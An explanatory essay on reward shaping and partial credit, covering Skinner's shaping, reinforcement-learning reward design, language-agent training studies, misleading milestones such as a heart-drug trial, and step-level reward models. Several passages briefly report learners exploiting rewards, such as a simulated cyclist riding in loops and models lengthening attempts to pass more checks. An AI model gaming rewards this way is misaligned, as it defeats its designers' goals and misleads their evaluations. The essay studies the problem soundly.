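# Reward Shaping and Partial Credit for Progress toward Distant Goals

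## What partial credit for progress is and where the idea comes from

Partial credit is any reward or score given for progress short of a goal. People use it when the goal is so distant or unlikely that success and failure alone give too little guidance. For example, a first-time novelist works for three years, sends her manuscript to publishers and gets a yes or a no. A no arrives long after the choices that caused it, and she is left guessing whether the trouble was the plot, the opening chapter or the market. A writing teacher who reads each chapter as it comes and praises the good ones gives her guidance while she is still writing.

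A teacher's praise for a chapter comes early enough to affect the novelist's next one, and it concerns one particular piece of work. It also gives her a second goal, pleasing her teacher, and the chapters that do this may not be the ones a publisher wants. Computer scientists call the deliberate use of such credit "reward shaping". It means adding partial credit to the final reward, which comes only when the goal is reached, in order to guide learning or effort. The word "shaping" comes from animal training.

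### Skinner's method

B. F. Skinner was an American psychologist who studied how rewards, which he preferred to call "reinforcement", change behaviour. His *How to Teach Animals* (1951) explained to readers at home how to get a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard door with its nose. A trainer who waited for the dog to touch the handle before feeding it might wait a long time.

The trainer first needs a reward that can be delivered immediately. Skinner thought a delay of even one second ruins much of the effect, and food takes longer than that to deliver. So the trainer repeatedly sounds a clicker and tosses a scrap of food right afterwards, until the dog turns to the feeding spot as soon as it hears the click. After that, the click itself works as a reward.

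The trainer then clicks for any movement, however slight. Once the dog is moving about, the trainer clicks only when it turns toward the cupboard. Soon the dog faces the cupboard most of the time, and the trainer clicks only for a step closer. When the dog stands near the door, the trainer rewards only head movements that bring the nose toward the handle, until the nose touches it. Skinner estimated that the whole job would take about five minutes, even for a beginner.

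The method works because behaviour varies. A dog that holds its head at a certain height will sometimes, by chance, hold it a little higher. If the trainer picks a line on the far wall and clicks whenever the dog's head rises above it, the dog raises its head that high more often, and the chance variation now reaches heights that the dog almost never reached before. The trainer can then pick a higher line, so the dog never has to do something far outside its current range.

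Each time the trainer sets a new standard, they also stop rewarding the earlier behavior. Once a dog has learned to approach the cupboard, it no longer gets clicks just for looking at it, so it can't keep earning rewards without going further. But if the trainer waits too long for the next step, the dog may stop facing the cupboard altogether. In that case, Skinner advised going back to recover the lost response before moving on.

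Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, dates the first time Skinner shaped an animal by hand to 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill. His lever-pressing rats of the 1930s got their food from an automatic apparatus, although Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, trace the discovery to a rat that he rewarded for moving toward a lever. Skinner had probably never trained a dog this way when his article with these instructions appeared, according to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001). A writer from the magazine *Look* tested him by bringing a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asking him to teach her to run up a wall. Skinner taped stripes to the wall as a gauge, used the photographer's flash in place of the click, and had Agnes running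 up the wall within twenty minutes.

The demonstration used only one dog, and Peterson adds that Dalmatians are great jumpers and that the stripes may have given Agnes something to aim at. It therefore lends little support to Skinner's further claim that all normal dogs learn about equally easily. The method's later record is more convincing. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* lists zoos that have used shaping to take blood from chimpanzees and grizzly bears and to get antelopes to walk into crates.

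Shaping also happens when nobody intends it. Skinner described a busy mother who does not answer when her child calls quietly, but answers when it raises its voice. The child starts calling more loudly. Once she gets used to the new level, she responds only to still louder calls, and the child's volume rises again, just as the dog's head rose from line to line. She wanted a quiet child, but she taught it to be loud by answering only its loud calls.

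### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the part of computer science that took up Skinner's idea. A program tries actions in an unfamiliar environment, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher numbers. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their method on a small problem that is useful for explaining the terms. The learner starts in the top left corner of a 20 by 20 grid and has to find the bottom right corner, moving one square at a time.

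The *state* is the learner's current situation, including everything that affects what can happen next. In the grid, it is the learner's row and column; in chess, it is the position on the board plus facts such as whether a player may still castle. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "go right until you hit the wall, then go down". The *reward* is the number that the learner receives for what happens at a step and that it tries to increase. In the grid, the reward could be 1 for reaching the far corner and 0 for every other move.

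The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future. If $r_k$ is the reward that comes $k$ steps from now, the learner looks for the policy that makes this sum as large as possible on average:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 forty steps away, roughly the length of the shortest route through the grid, counts as $0.99^{40}$, or about 0.67. On a wandering route of four hundred steps, the same reward counts as about 0.02. Discounting therefore makes the learner prefer short routes, but it also shrinks the value of distant goals.

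Reward is *sparse* when it comes rarely, often only at the end, as in the grid where only one square gives a reward. It is *dense* when it comes at many steps, as it would if the learner also received a small reward for every move to the right or down.

The first of two difficulties with sparse reward is that the learner may never reach it. A program with no prior knowledge starts by acting more or less at random, and on a complex problem its chance of reaching the goal that way can be extremely small, as Martin (2004) observes in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*. In a task that needs ten correct choices in a row, each with two options, a random learner gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average, and until then it has nothing to learn from. If a trainer rewards each correct choice as it happens, and the learner repeats whatever earned a reward, it needs about two tries per choice,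 or twenty in all.

The other difficulty remains even after a success. The learner has made many decisions and received one number, and it has to work out which decisions deserve the credit. The novelist with her single rejection letter has the same problem. It is called the temporal credit assignment problem, and Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as perhaps the biggest challenge of the field.

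Partial credit eases both. In the notation that Harutyunyan and colleagues use, the designer replaces the original reward $R$ with

$$R' = R + F,$$

where $F$ is the credit for progress. Laud tried this on a simulated two-legged walking machine. After 10,000 practice runs the learner without added credit covered a little under 8 metres on average, and the learner with it covered more than 10. The second learner had overtaken the best result of the first after only 2,000 runs. Laud had to cut the added credit to a quarter of its original size, though, because at full size one unlucky outcome could make a good action look like a bad one. Even helpful credit can be too loud.

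### How the word changed its meaning

Researchers in robotics and machine learning took up the term during the 1990s. In 1993, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti trained a small mobile robot with the help of an outside trainer, whose suggestions they turned into a control strategy. The following year, Maja Matarić taught a group of robots to forage. According to Laud, she enriched their rewards with "progress estimators" that evaluated how a robot was doing along the way and with separate rewards for several goals. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a chosen place, and they credited behavioural psychology with ideas for such problems.

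For a while researchers used the word "shaping" for different techniques. Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, stayed close to Skinner and trained a mobile robot by successive approximations, gradually editing behaviours it already had. Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, still listed two relevant meanings: gradually making a task harder until it reaches full difficulty, and adding intermediate rewards without changing the task. They gave the bicycle work as an example of the first, although Laud had described it a year earlier as an example of the second.

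The second meaning of "shaping" became the more common one. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, reported that people in reinforcement learning sometimes used the word in the animal trainer's sense, but more often only for methods that combine the extra signal with the task's own reward. Wiewiora (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, left out the raising of standards and defined the term as giving extra reward for progress toward a good solution, on top of a natural reward such as a won game or a financial profit.

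Skinner's trainer has one supply of food and keeps changing what the dog must do to earn it. The designer of a shaped reward leaves the final reward unchanged and adds a second reward for progress. In the simplest version, a step toward the goal earns the same extra reward however many attempts the learner has made, so a learner that finds a way to keep taking such steps without arriving has no reason to arrive. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist did this by riding in a loop.

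Some later methods do adjust the credit during training, and people who give rewards in person may do so without thinking about it. Knox and Stone suspected that human trainers expect more as the learner improves, so that the same approval takes better work to earn. They had not tested this, but if they were right, a person pressing a reward button works more like Skinner with his clicker than like a fixed formula.

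### Four uses of partial credit

Rewards for dogs and programs are meant to change what these learners do next time. People also give partial credit for other purposes, four of which could apply to the novelist.

Her teacher's comments are meant to train her. They succeed if her later chapters improve, even if they are not accurate measurements. A teacher may reasonably praise a clumsy first chapter because a beginner cannot yet meet a stricter standard, much as Skinner's trainer clicks for any movement.

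The novelist may also set herself a target of 500 words a day and mark each day she meets it on a calendar. The marks help keep her writing, though she learns nothing about writing from them. Unlike the dog, she knows the reward is a device, and because she invented it, she can also cheat, change the rules or stop caring.

Suppose next that she gives up after 200 pages and an editor has to judge them. A score can no longer improve her attempt, so accuracy now matters most. Generous scoring that did no harm when a teacher did it would mislead a publisher who is deciding whether to pay another writer to finish the book.

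Finally, she may think that her book has a two percent chance of publication and that another year of revision would raise it to four percent. The book will probably go unpublished either way, so she would never see the improvement. Whether she should regard the doubled chance as an achievement is a question about her attitude to an uncertain outcome. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's "dignity points", which count gains in humanity's odds of survival, are an example of this kind of credit.

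People get confused when they use a number made for one of these purposes for another. Having finished three hundred pages is a good reason for a writer to keep going, but it is poor evidence that a publisher will accept the book. An editor's score may be meant only to judge one abandoned manuscript, but it starts to influence how other writers write as soon as they learn how the editor arrived at it.

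Skinner's dog learned to go to the cupboard handle and the busy mother's child learned to shout, both through rewards for small steps. The central question about partial credit is when it helps someone reach the goal and when it changes what they are pursuing.

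## Deciding whether to give partial credit at all

Partial credit can save a learner an enormous amount of searching. In the earlier task of ten two-way choices, a random learner needed about 20 guesses when a trainer rewarded each right one, against 1,024 complete attempts without such help. Credit that comes less often saves less. Suppose the trainer confirms the learner's progress only after every $k$ correct choices, so that it can keep those and go on. It needs $2^k$ tries on average to get through each stretch of $k$ choices. Each try takes $k$ guesses and there are $10/k$ stretches, so the whole task takes

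$$\frac{10}{k} \times 2^k \times k = 10 \times 2^k$$

guesses. If the trainer confirms every second choice, that is 40 guesses, and with one confirmation halfway and one at the end it is 320. A learner that finds out only at the end needs 10,240. Each further choice that it has to make without feedback doubles the work.

These figures are for a learner that knows nothing. A learner that already makes each choice correctly 80% of the time completes all ten in about one attempt in nine, so it soon has successes to learn from. The figures also require a trainer who can recognise a right choice. A trainer who could explain the right choices would have little use for partial credit. Skinner needed it because he could recognise a good movement of the dog's head but could not describe one to the dog.

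### Where credit is useless or harmful

A learner that could foresee every consequence of its actions would need no partial credit. In the 20 by 20 grid, the shortest route from corner to corner takes 38 moves. A planner that can look 38 moves ahead finds such a route from the final reward alone. Partial credit cannot improve its choice and may make it worse.

By contrast, until it comes within three moves of the goal, a planner that looks only three moves ahead finds no reward and has no reason to prefer one direction to another. If the designer rewards it for each step closer and penalizes it equally for each step away, it heads for the goal from the start, because the credit makes up for the 35 moves of foresight it lacks.

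If the grid also has a dead end five squares deep, with its closed end toward the goal, the same credit draws the short-sighted planner in. To get out, the planner would have to move five squares away from the goal, but it looks only three moves ahead and finds only losses, so it stays. Without credit, it would have moved at random and eventually wandered out.

The novelist can get into the same position if her teacher praises her for every finished page, because she then has a reason to keep the 200 pages that her book would be better without. A designer can give credit in a form that ensures the best policies for the original goal remain the best, as the section on rewarding progress explains. But that guarantee concerns a learner's total reward over the long run, so it does not help a planner that looks only three moves ahead.

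### Why a limited learner may need a different reward

Reward usually has two jobs. It expresses what the designer wants, and it guides the learner from one moment to the next. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. They had evolution in mind, where reproductive success is what counts in the end, though animals act on nearer things such as hunger, thirst and curiosity. In their framework, a fitness function $F$ gives a score to the learner's whole history, and a separate reward function $r$ drives its learning. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

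$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\,[F(h_r)]$$

Here $h_r$ is the history that results when this learner uses reward $r$ to adapt to an environment drawn at random from those it may face. If the designer's goal is among the candidate rewards, the best candidate does at least as well as that goal, and the open question is whether another reward does better.

Singh and colleagues built a 6 by 6 grid of four rooms, joined by gaps in the walls. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their locations changed between simulated lifetimes. The learner gained one point of fitness for each time step it was not hungry, and eating kept hunger away for only one step. Drinking did not directly add fitness, but the learner could not eat while thirsty. After drinking, it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

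The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For every function they ran a standard learning program over lifetimes of 75,000 steps and counted the fitness. Many functions did better than the best one that rewarded eating alone. The best of all gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
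|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

While hungry, the learner received 0.04 more reward per step when it was not thirsty. This difference gave it partial credit for drinking, which was progress toward eating. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based only on eating included a similar penalty for thirst.

A perfect planner would have gone to the water even without the penalty, because a thirsty learner cannot eat. The simulated learner had to discover this by trial and error during a limited lifetime, and the penalty gave it a reason to drink before it made that discovery.

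Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of values around it helped. A drink lasts ten steps on average, so at 0.04 it prevents about 0.4 in penalties, less than the reward for a single meal. Some other reward functions made not being thirsty so rewarding that the learner spent far more of its life well watered and ate too little. Singh and colleagues found the right value by exhaustive search in simulation, which few trainers can do. Their experiment is good evidence that a helpful reward exists, but weaker evidence that someone who has to guess will find it.

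The learner did very badly when it was rewarded for eating and got zero for everything else. The researchers suspected that this had to do with exploration. The learner starts with estimates close to zero for every action. If hunger carries a small penalty, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the untried ones, so it tries something new. With a reward of zero, failure doesn't push it to explore in this way.

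Sorg, Singh and Lewis generalized this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claiming that well-chosen internal rewards can make up for an artificial learner's limited computation. In a companion paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) proposed a way to adjust the reward while the learner is running, so that the designer need not test thousands of candidates beforehand. On this view, the right amount of credit depends on the learner as well as the task, so credit that helps a planner that looks three moves ahead doesn't help one that looks 38 moves ahead.

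### How much time credit saves

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how learning time depends on the wait for feedback. They defined the "reward horizon", roughly the number of decisions a learner must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first of them. A task has a reward horizon of $H$ if two conditions hold in every state the best policy visits. First, looking only at the next $H$ steps is enough to identify the best first action. Second, the difference between the best plan and its rivals is large enough, relative to the random variation in their rewards, to show up after a reasonable number of trials.

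They then designed a simple learning procedure. Whenever the learner reaches an unfamiliar state, it tries out every possible plan of length $H$ from there, keeps the first action of the best one, and moves on. If each state offers $A$ actions and each action has at most $m$ possible results, there are up to

$$m^{H-1} A^H$$

plans to compare. With two actions and no randomness this comes to $2^H$, which is 2 for a horizon of one step and 1,024 for a horizon of ten, as in the guessing task.

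In their analysis, learning time grows exponentially with the reward horizon and depends on the number of states along good routes, not the total number of states. Credit that shortens the horizon can therefore make a task with a vast number of states manageable, because the learner never has to explore most of them.

The definition also rules out misleading credit. In the grid with the dead end, a planner that looks a few steps ahead gets quick feedback, but that feedback leads it into the dead end. The reward horizon is still at least as long as the detour, however often the designer gives credit.

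Laud and DeJong proved their result only for their own procedure. To see whether an ordinary learning program benefits too, they used Laud's simulated two-legged walker, whose attempts lasted about 30 actions. They took the best credit function from their earlier work and changed only how often they gave credit. With credit at every action, the walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 attempts. It took 2,700 attempts when they gave the average credit every five actions, 4,500 when they gave it every fifteen, and 7,000 with no credit.

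This is a fivefold reduction, far smaller than the exponential formula might suggest. One likely reason is that the walker's task was to cover as much distance as possible, so even without partial credit, a short walk scored better than a fall at the start. In the guessing task, every failure gets the same score.

### Travel plans with four kinds of reward

Language models that use software tools for long tasks face the same difficulty, because one mistake among dozens of steps can ruin the result. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The model gets a request such as a seven-day trip for two through three Texan cities on a $5,000 budget, with no flights and a room where smoking is allowed. It searches a database for transport, restaurants, sights and places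 to stay, then writes an itinerary.

A program checks the itinerary against two lists. One contains common-sense rules, for instance that the traveller should not eat at the same restaurant twice. The other contains the customer's demands. The plan succeeds only if it passes every check on both lists. The four rewards differed in how much they paid for less than that:

- The summed reward added together the share of checks passed on each list, a point for each completed list, and the other sub-scores.
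- The semi-sparse reward paid a point for each completed list and another for full success.
- The success-only reward paid one point for a fully correct plan and nothing otherwise.
- The gradually sparser reward used the summed version for two rounds of training, the semi-sparse version for two more, and success alone for the fifth.

A plan that follows every common-sense rule and meets four of the customer's five demands scores 2.8 under the summed reward, 1 under the semi-sparse reward, and 0 under the reward for success alone.

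Wu and colleagues call the summed reward dense, but the model receives all four rewards only after it finishes the itinerary, and none of them gives credit for a good search along the way. The experiment therefore tests how finely to grade a finished attempt, not how early to give feedback.

The researchers used models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. They first had each model imitate about 1,200 successful examples from a stronger model. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,000 new requests and tested it on 1,000 others. They also gave the models seven sets of factual questions to answer with a Wikipedia search tool, to see whether the training carried over to other work. The table gives the percentage of successful travel plans and the average percentage of correct answers.

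| Reward | Plans, 1.5B | Plans, 3B | Plans, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| Summed | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| Success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| Gradually sparser | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

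Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance, that the largest does best with the summed reward, and that rewarding success alone is not good enough. Their results support this only weakly. Rewarding success alone came second at two of the three model sizes, and at the smallest size it was 1.1 points behind the winner. With 1,000 test requests, chance can easily move a score by a point or two, and variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. The choice of reward made a difference of 3 to 6 points at each size, while reinforcement learning with any of the four rewards added at least 23 points.

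The imitation stage probably explains why rewarding only success worked so well. The training method has the model attempt each request eight times and strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight score zero, the model learns nothing from them. Before imitation, the models succeeded on at most 0.1 percent of requests, so success-only reward would have taught them almost nothing. Afterwards, even the smallest model succeeded 6.9 percent of the time. If all requests were equally hard, about 44 percent of that model's groups of eight would contain at least one success.

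Partial credit may also hurt a model's performance outside the task it is trained on. The summed reward gave the 7-billion-parameter model its best travel plans, but its score on factual questions fell from 41.9 to 36.7. Wu and colleagues blame overly detailed rewards, which they think tie the model too closely to the travel task. However, the score also fell, to 38.7, under the success-only reward, which contains no partial credit. No reward lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score. Training on a narrow task seems to carry some risk of such a drop whatever the reward, and one type of outside test is not enough to show how much partial credit adds to that risk.

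Two other changes affected success more than changing the reward did. With the 3-billion-parameter model and the gradually sparser reward, training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests led to 49.9 percent success, while training on hard ones alone led to 25.9 percent. Partial credit did not make up for training only on tasks that were too hard for the model. For the smallest model, keeping the semi-sparse reward but switching to a training method that explores more widely raised success from 30.1 to 37.5 percent.

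### A larger agent with credit for passed tests

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a much larger model to work at a Linux command line, on jobs such as finding which of several hundred changes to a program introduced a fault. They first rewarded only complete success, which raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 test tasks, from 43.8 to 47.2 percent. But on many of the harder training tasks, the model earned zero whether it had done half the work or none.

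For the model they named T1, they used training tasks that come with several separate checks, and they set the reward at

$$r = \frac{\text{number of checks passed}}{20}.$$

The reward depends on the number of checks passed rather than the share, because harder tasks have more checks. Passing ten checks out of twenty earns 0.5, while passing two out of four earns 0.1, although both are half of the task. This makes sense only if each check represents a similar amount of work, which the task designers tried to ensure.

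T1 receives this reward once, at the end of an attempt that may involve hundreds of commands, with no extra reward for individual steps. A second network, called the critic, learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. Training then makes an action more likely if the attempt earns a higher reward than the critic predicted at that point. The critic thus provides some of the guidance that step-by-step credit would, without anyone having to decide in advance which commands count as progress.

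T1 reached 64.0 percent, but its 17-point lead over the earlier run may not come from partial credit, because T1 also had different training tasks, a critic with prior training, and a starting model that already scored 49.4 percent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run the comparison that would isolate the reward's effect. The 64.0 is also the best score among eleven checkpoints that they evaluated on the same 89 tasks, so it probably slightly overstates the model's performance.

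Another of their runs suggests that the credit was not enough by itself. It kept the same reward and tasks but used the TravelPlanner study's training method, which compares attempts in groups and has no critic. That run scored 51.7 percent after both ten and twenty steps, while T1 had reached 56.2 percent after ten.

The gains were also small on hard tasks, where the case for partial credit is strongest. T1 scored 78 percent on tasks of medium difficulty, up from 58 percent for its starting model, but only 33 percent on hard ones, up from 30. The training system may have contributed, because it started more attempts than it needed and cancelled the slowest, which tend to be on hard tasks. T1 also averaged 94 turns per test task, compared with 32 for its starting model. In earlier experiments with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues had seen attempts keep getting longer under this reward,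 since a model that keeps going may pass one more check.

### Conditions for and against giving credit

Before adding partial credit, a designer can let the learner try the task a few hundred times and count its successes. If it succeeds in a few percent of attempts, rewarding success alone may do nearly as well as any partial credit, as it did for the travel planners. If it never succeeds, it needs other guidance. Partial credit is one option, but good examples to imitate or easier tasks may be safer, because neither changes what the learner is rewarded for.

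The case for partial credit is strongest when success is very rare, the learner cannot look far ahead, and the designer can reliably recognise a step that brings the goal nearer. Separate tests for separate parts of a program come close to meeting the last condition, provided the parts are needed for the whole. Partial credit is also more attractive when each attempt takes a lot of work, such as hours of computing or years of writing, because a yes or no at the end gives the learner little information for that effort.

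The case for partial credit weakens when a good route involves setbacks, or when nobody knows what a good route looks like. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that the Go program AlphaGo could find its 37th move in a famous game, which surprised experts, because its reward did not prescribe how to play. They also warn that each added reward component gives the learner something new to exploit. A reward for success alone gives the learner less to exploit, although it can still be earned by reaching a right answer through faulty reasoning.

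A designer who gives partial credit can plan to withdraw it. Credit that compensates for inexperience becomes unnecessary as the learner improves, but the learner may still pursue it for its own sake. The gradually sparser reward is based on this reasoning, and it produced the best travel plans at the two smaller sizes and the worst at the largest. The right time to withdraw credit probably differs between learners, so it is safer to watch how often the learner succeeds than to set a date in advance. The decision is even harder when the learners are people, because a milestone can also change how much they want to continue.

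## Choosing what counts as progress

Suppose a company is developing a product in five stages, and a failure at any stage ends the project. Each of the first four stages has a 95% chance of succeeding, and the last has a 10% chance. After the fourth stage, a manager can truthfully report that the project is 80% complete, but its chance of success has risen only from 8.1% to 10%.

The 8.1% is the chance of getting through all five stages, $0.95^4 \times 0.10$. Finishing each safe stage removes one factor of 0.95, so the chance rises slightly each time until only the risky stage is left. The last column of the table gives the chance of success if the company tackles the risky stage first.

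| Stages finished | Share of stages | Chance of success, risky stage last | Chance of success, risky stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 8.6% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 9.0% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 60% | 9.5% | 90.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% | 95% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Starting with the risky stage would save the company from paying for the other four in the nine cases out of ten where the risky one fails. But a manager whose bonus depends on the share of stages finished does better by leaving the risky stage until last.

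The *share of steps done* is popular because steps are easy to count. It is a fair guide to the remaining work when every step is almost certain to succeed, as in painting a fence, but it misleads when most of the risk lies in one or two steps.

Distance to the goal, counted in rows and columns, works well in an open grid but overrates a learner stuck in a dead end. The length of the shortest open route would be accurate, but a designer who knows that route could give it to the learner instead.

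A designer can also list *milestones*, results that an attempt should produce on the way, and give credit for each one. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 tasks. In each task, an AI agent has up to three hours to work out from examples how a piece of scientific or engineering software behaves, and then write a program that behaves the same way. Fifteen models averaged 0.221 when a program scored their work as pass or fail, and 0.653 when the score was based on six successive stages. Li and colleagues conclude that pass-or-fail scoring discards substantial progress.

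Scoring only final success does discard information about partial progress, but the gap between the average partial-credit score and the success rate also depends on how the designers divided credit among the stages. If each stage of the five-stage project earned equal credit, the average score would be 0.72, although only 8% of such projects succeed.

The *chance of success from here* avoids this problem because it weights each step by how much it contributes to reaching the goal, which also makes it a natural standard for judging decisions. It is also the hardest measure to obtain, and it depends on who will carry on the work. An experienced writer might have a 30% chance of getting an abandoned 200-page manuscript published, while a beginner has 2%, so the same pages represent different amounts of progress for each.

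### A heart drug that improved the wrong thing

People often choose milestones by looking at what successful attempts have in common. Published novelists usually have an agent, so signing with one looks like progress for a first-time novelist. An agent may improve her chances by knowing which editors to approach. But agents also prefer writers who would probably have succeeded without them, so part of the link between having an agent and being published comes from whom agents choose. If she pays someone who accepts every client to act as her agent, she reaches the milestone, but her chance of publication hardly changes.

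Comparing writers with and without agents cannot separate the two effects. That requires an experiment that brings about the milestone in randomly chosen cases and compares their results with the rest, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial did.

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system and leave the patient with ventricular extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has had time to fill. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* quotes the standard account of the case, in which such beats reduce the blood supply and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, which is fatal unless treated quickly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that they would also prevent sudden deaths.

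*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from the first half of the 1980s had already linked one of these drugs, flecainide, to new rhythm disturbances, especially in patients with heart disease. The trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives.

The researchers enrolled 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable monitor. They assigned 755 to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 to a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial after an average of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die of a rhythm disturbance as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times as likely to die of any cause (1.6 to 4.5). A follow-up trial of a third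 drug also ended early, in 1992, because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests.

The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats as intended, but the patients' risk of death more than doubled. A doctor who judged the treatment by the number of extra beats on the monitor would have recorded steady progress.

These results do not prove that extra beats are harmless. The beats may be only a sign of a damaged heart, which stays damaged when they stop. Or they may contribute to some deaths, while the drugs caused more deaths in another way. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* gives some support to the second explanation because rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply were about equally common in both groups but killed more of the patients on the drugs. In that case, reaching the milestone could itself help patients survive and still be a bad thing to reward, because the drugs used to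 reach it did more harm than good.

A test of a milestone therefore applies to a particular group and a particular means of reaching the milestone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the trial's result too freely to people with other heart conditions, for whom they had no direct evidence. The same caution applies to a milestone that has passed its test, since agents who help novelists may do nothing for poets.

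### Judges trained to score each step

A program can count how many tests another program passes, but it can't easily tell whether a step in a written maths solution is good. Researchers therefore train language models as judges. A process reward model scores each step of another model's work, whereas an outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared these two kinds of feedback on school math problems with whole-number answers. They showed human annotators each problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to identify the first major mistake, defined as a step that contained false information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The researchers labelled every step before this point correct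 and every later step incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

They then had a model with 70 billion parameters write 96 solutions to each test problem and used a judge to choose among them. The final answers were wrong 14.8% of the time with an outcome judge and 14.1% with a process judge. Among the solutions with correct answers, 4.4% contained a faulty step with the outcome judge and 3.5% with the process judge, but the annotators disagreed too often for this difference to mean much. When an objection from either of two annotators was enough to count a step as faulty, the rates rose to 8.3% and 6.5%.

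Both judges did far better than a simple vote among the 96 answers, which got 22.3% of answers wrong and left faulty steps in 11.4% of the correct ones. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the outcome judge's scores agreed more closely with the human labels for individual steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. On short school problems, a false step usually leads to a false answer, so a judge can learn to recognise bad steps from final-answer labels alone.

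In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used harder mathematics problems, from the MATH collection, and gathered far more labels. They built their judges from GPT-4. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and could choose neutral for cases such as a valid step that was a poor idea. The resulting dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

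Lightman and colleagues mostly gave the annotators solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current judge. The judge had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these solutions, so a human label was likely to improve the judge. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that labelling was about 2.6 times as efficient when solutions were chosen this way rather than at random.

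The score for a whole solution was the product of the judge's probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.3, the product falls to 0.25, so a single doubtful step gives an otherwise convincing solution a low score.

When the process judge picked the best of many solutions, it chose correctly on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition questions, with 100 solutions to choose from, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome judge and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two judges were trained on different solutions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of labelling steps. A smaller experiment trained both kinds of judge on the same solutions, and step labels still gave better results, although those labels came from the large process judge rather than people.

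These labels record whether a step is correct, not whether it makes progress. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. By this definition, copying out the question is a correct step, and so is finishing each of the first four stages of the five-stage project, because every successful project includes them.

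Human labels are also expensive. Math-Shepherd (2023) replaced them with sampling. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. The judge therefore learns to predict the chance of success from that step rather than whether the step is correct.

Sampled scores are noisy. If the true chance is 50% and the model makes eight attempts, the estimate is typically off by about 18 percentage points. To tell whether a step helped, a designer needs the difference between two such estimates, which is typically off by 25 points. The survey by Yang and colleagues cites a finding that sampled labels are often worse than human ones, and a proposal to keep only the labels on which the two agree.

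### Scoring the change in the chance of success

By 2024, using automatically trained process judges as rewards in reinforcement learning had improved results by only 1 to 2% over outcome judges. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rewarding Progress* that the judges measured the wrong thing, and proposed rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of a correct answer.

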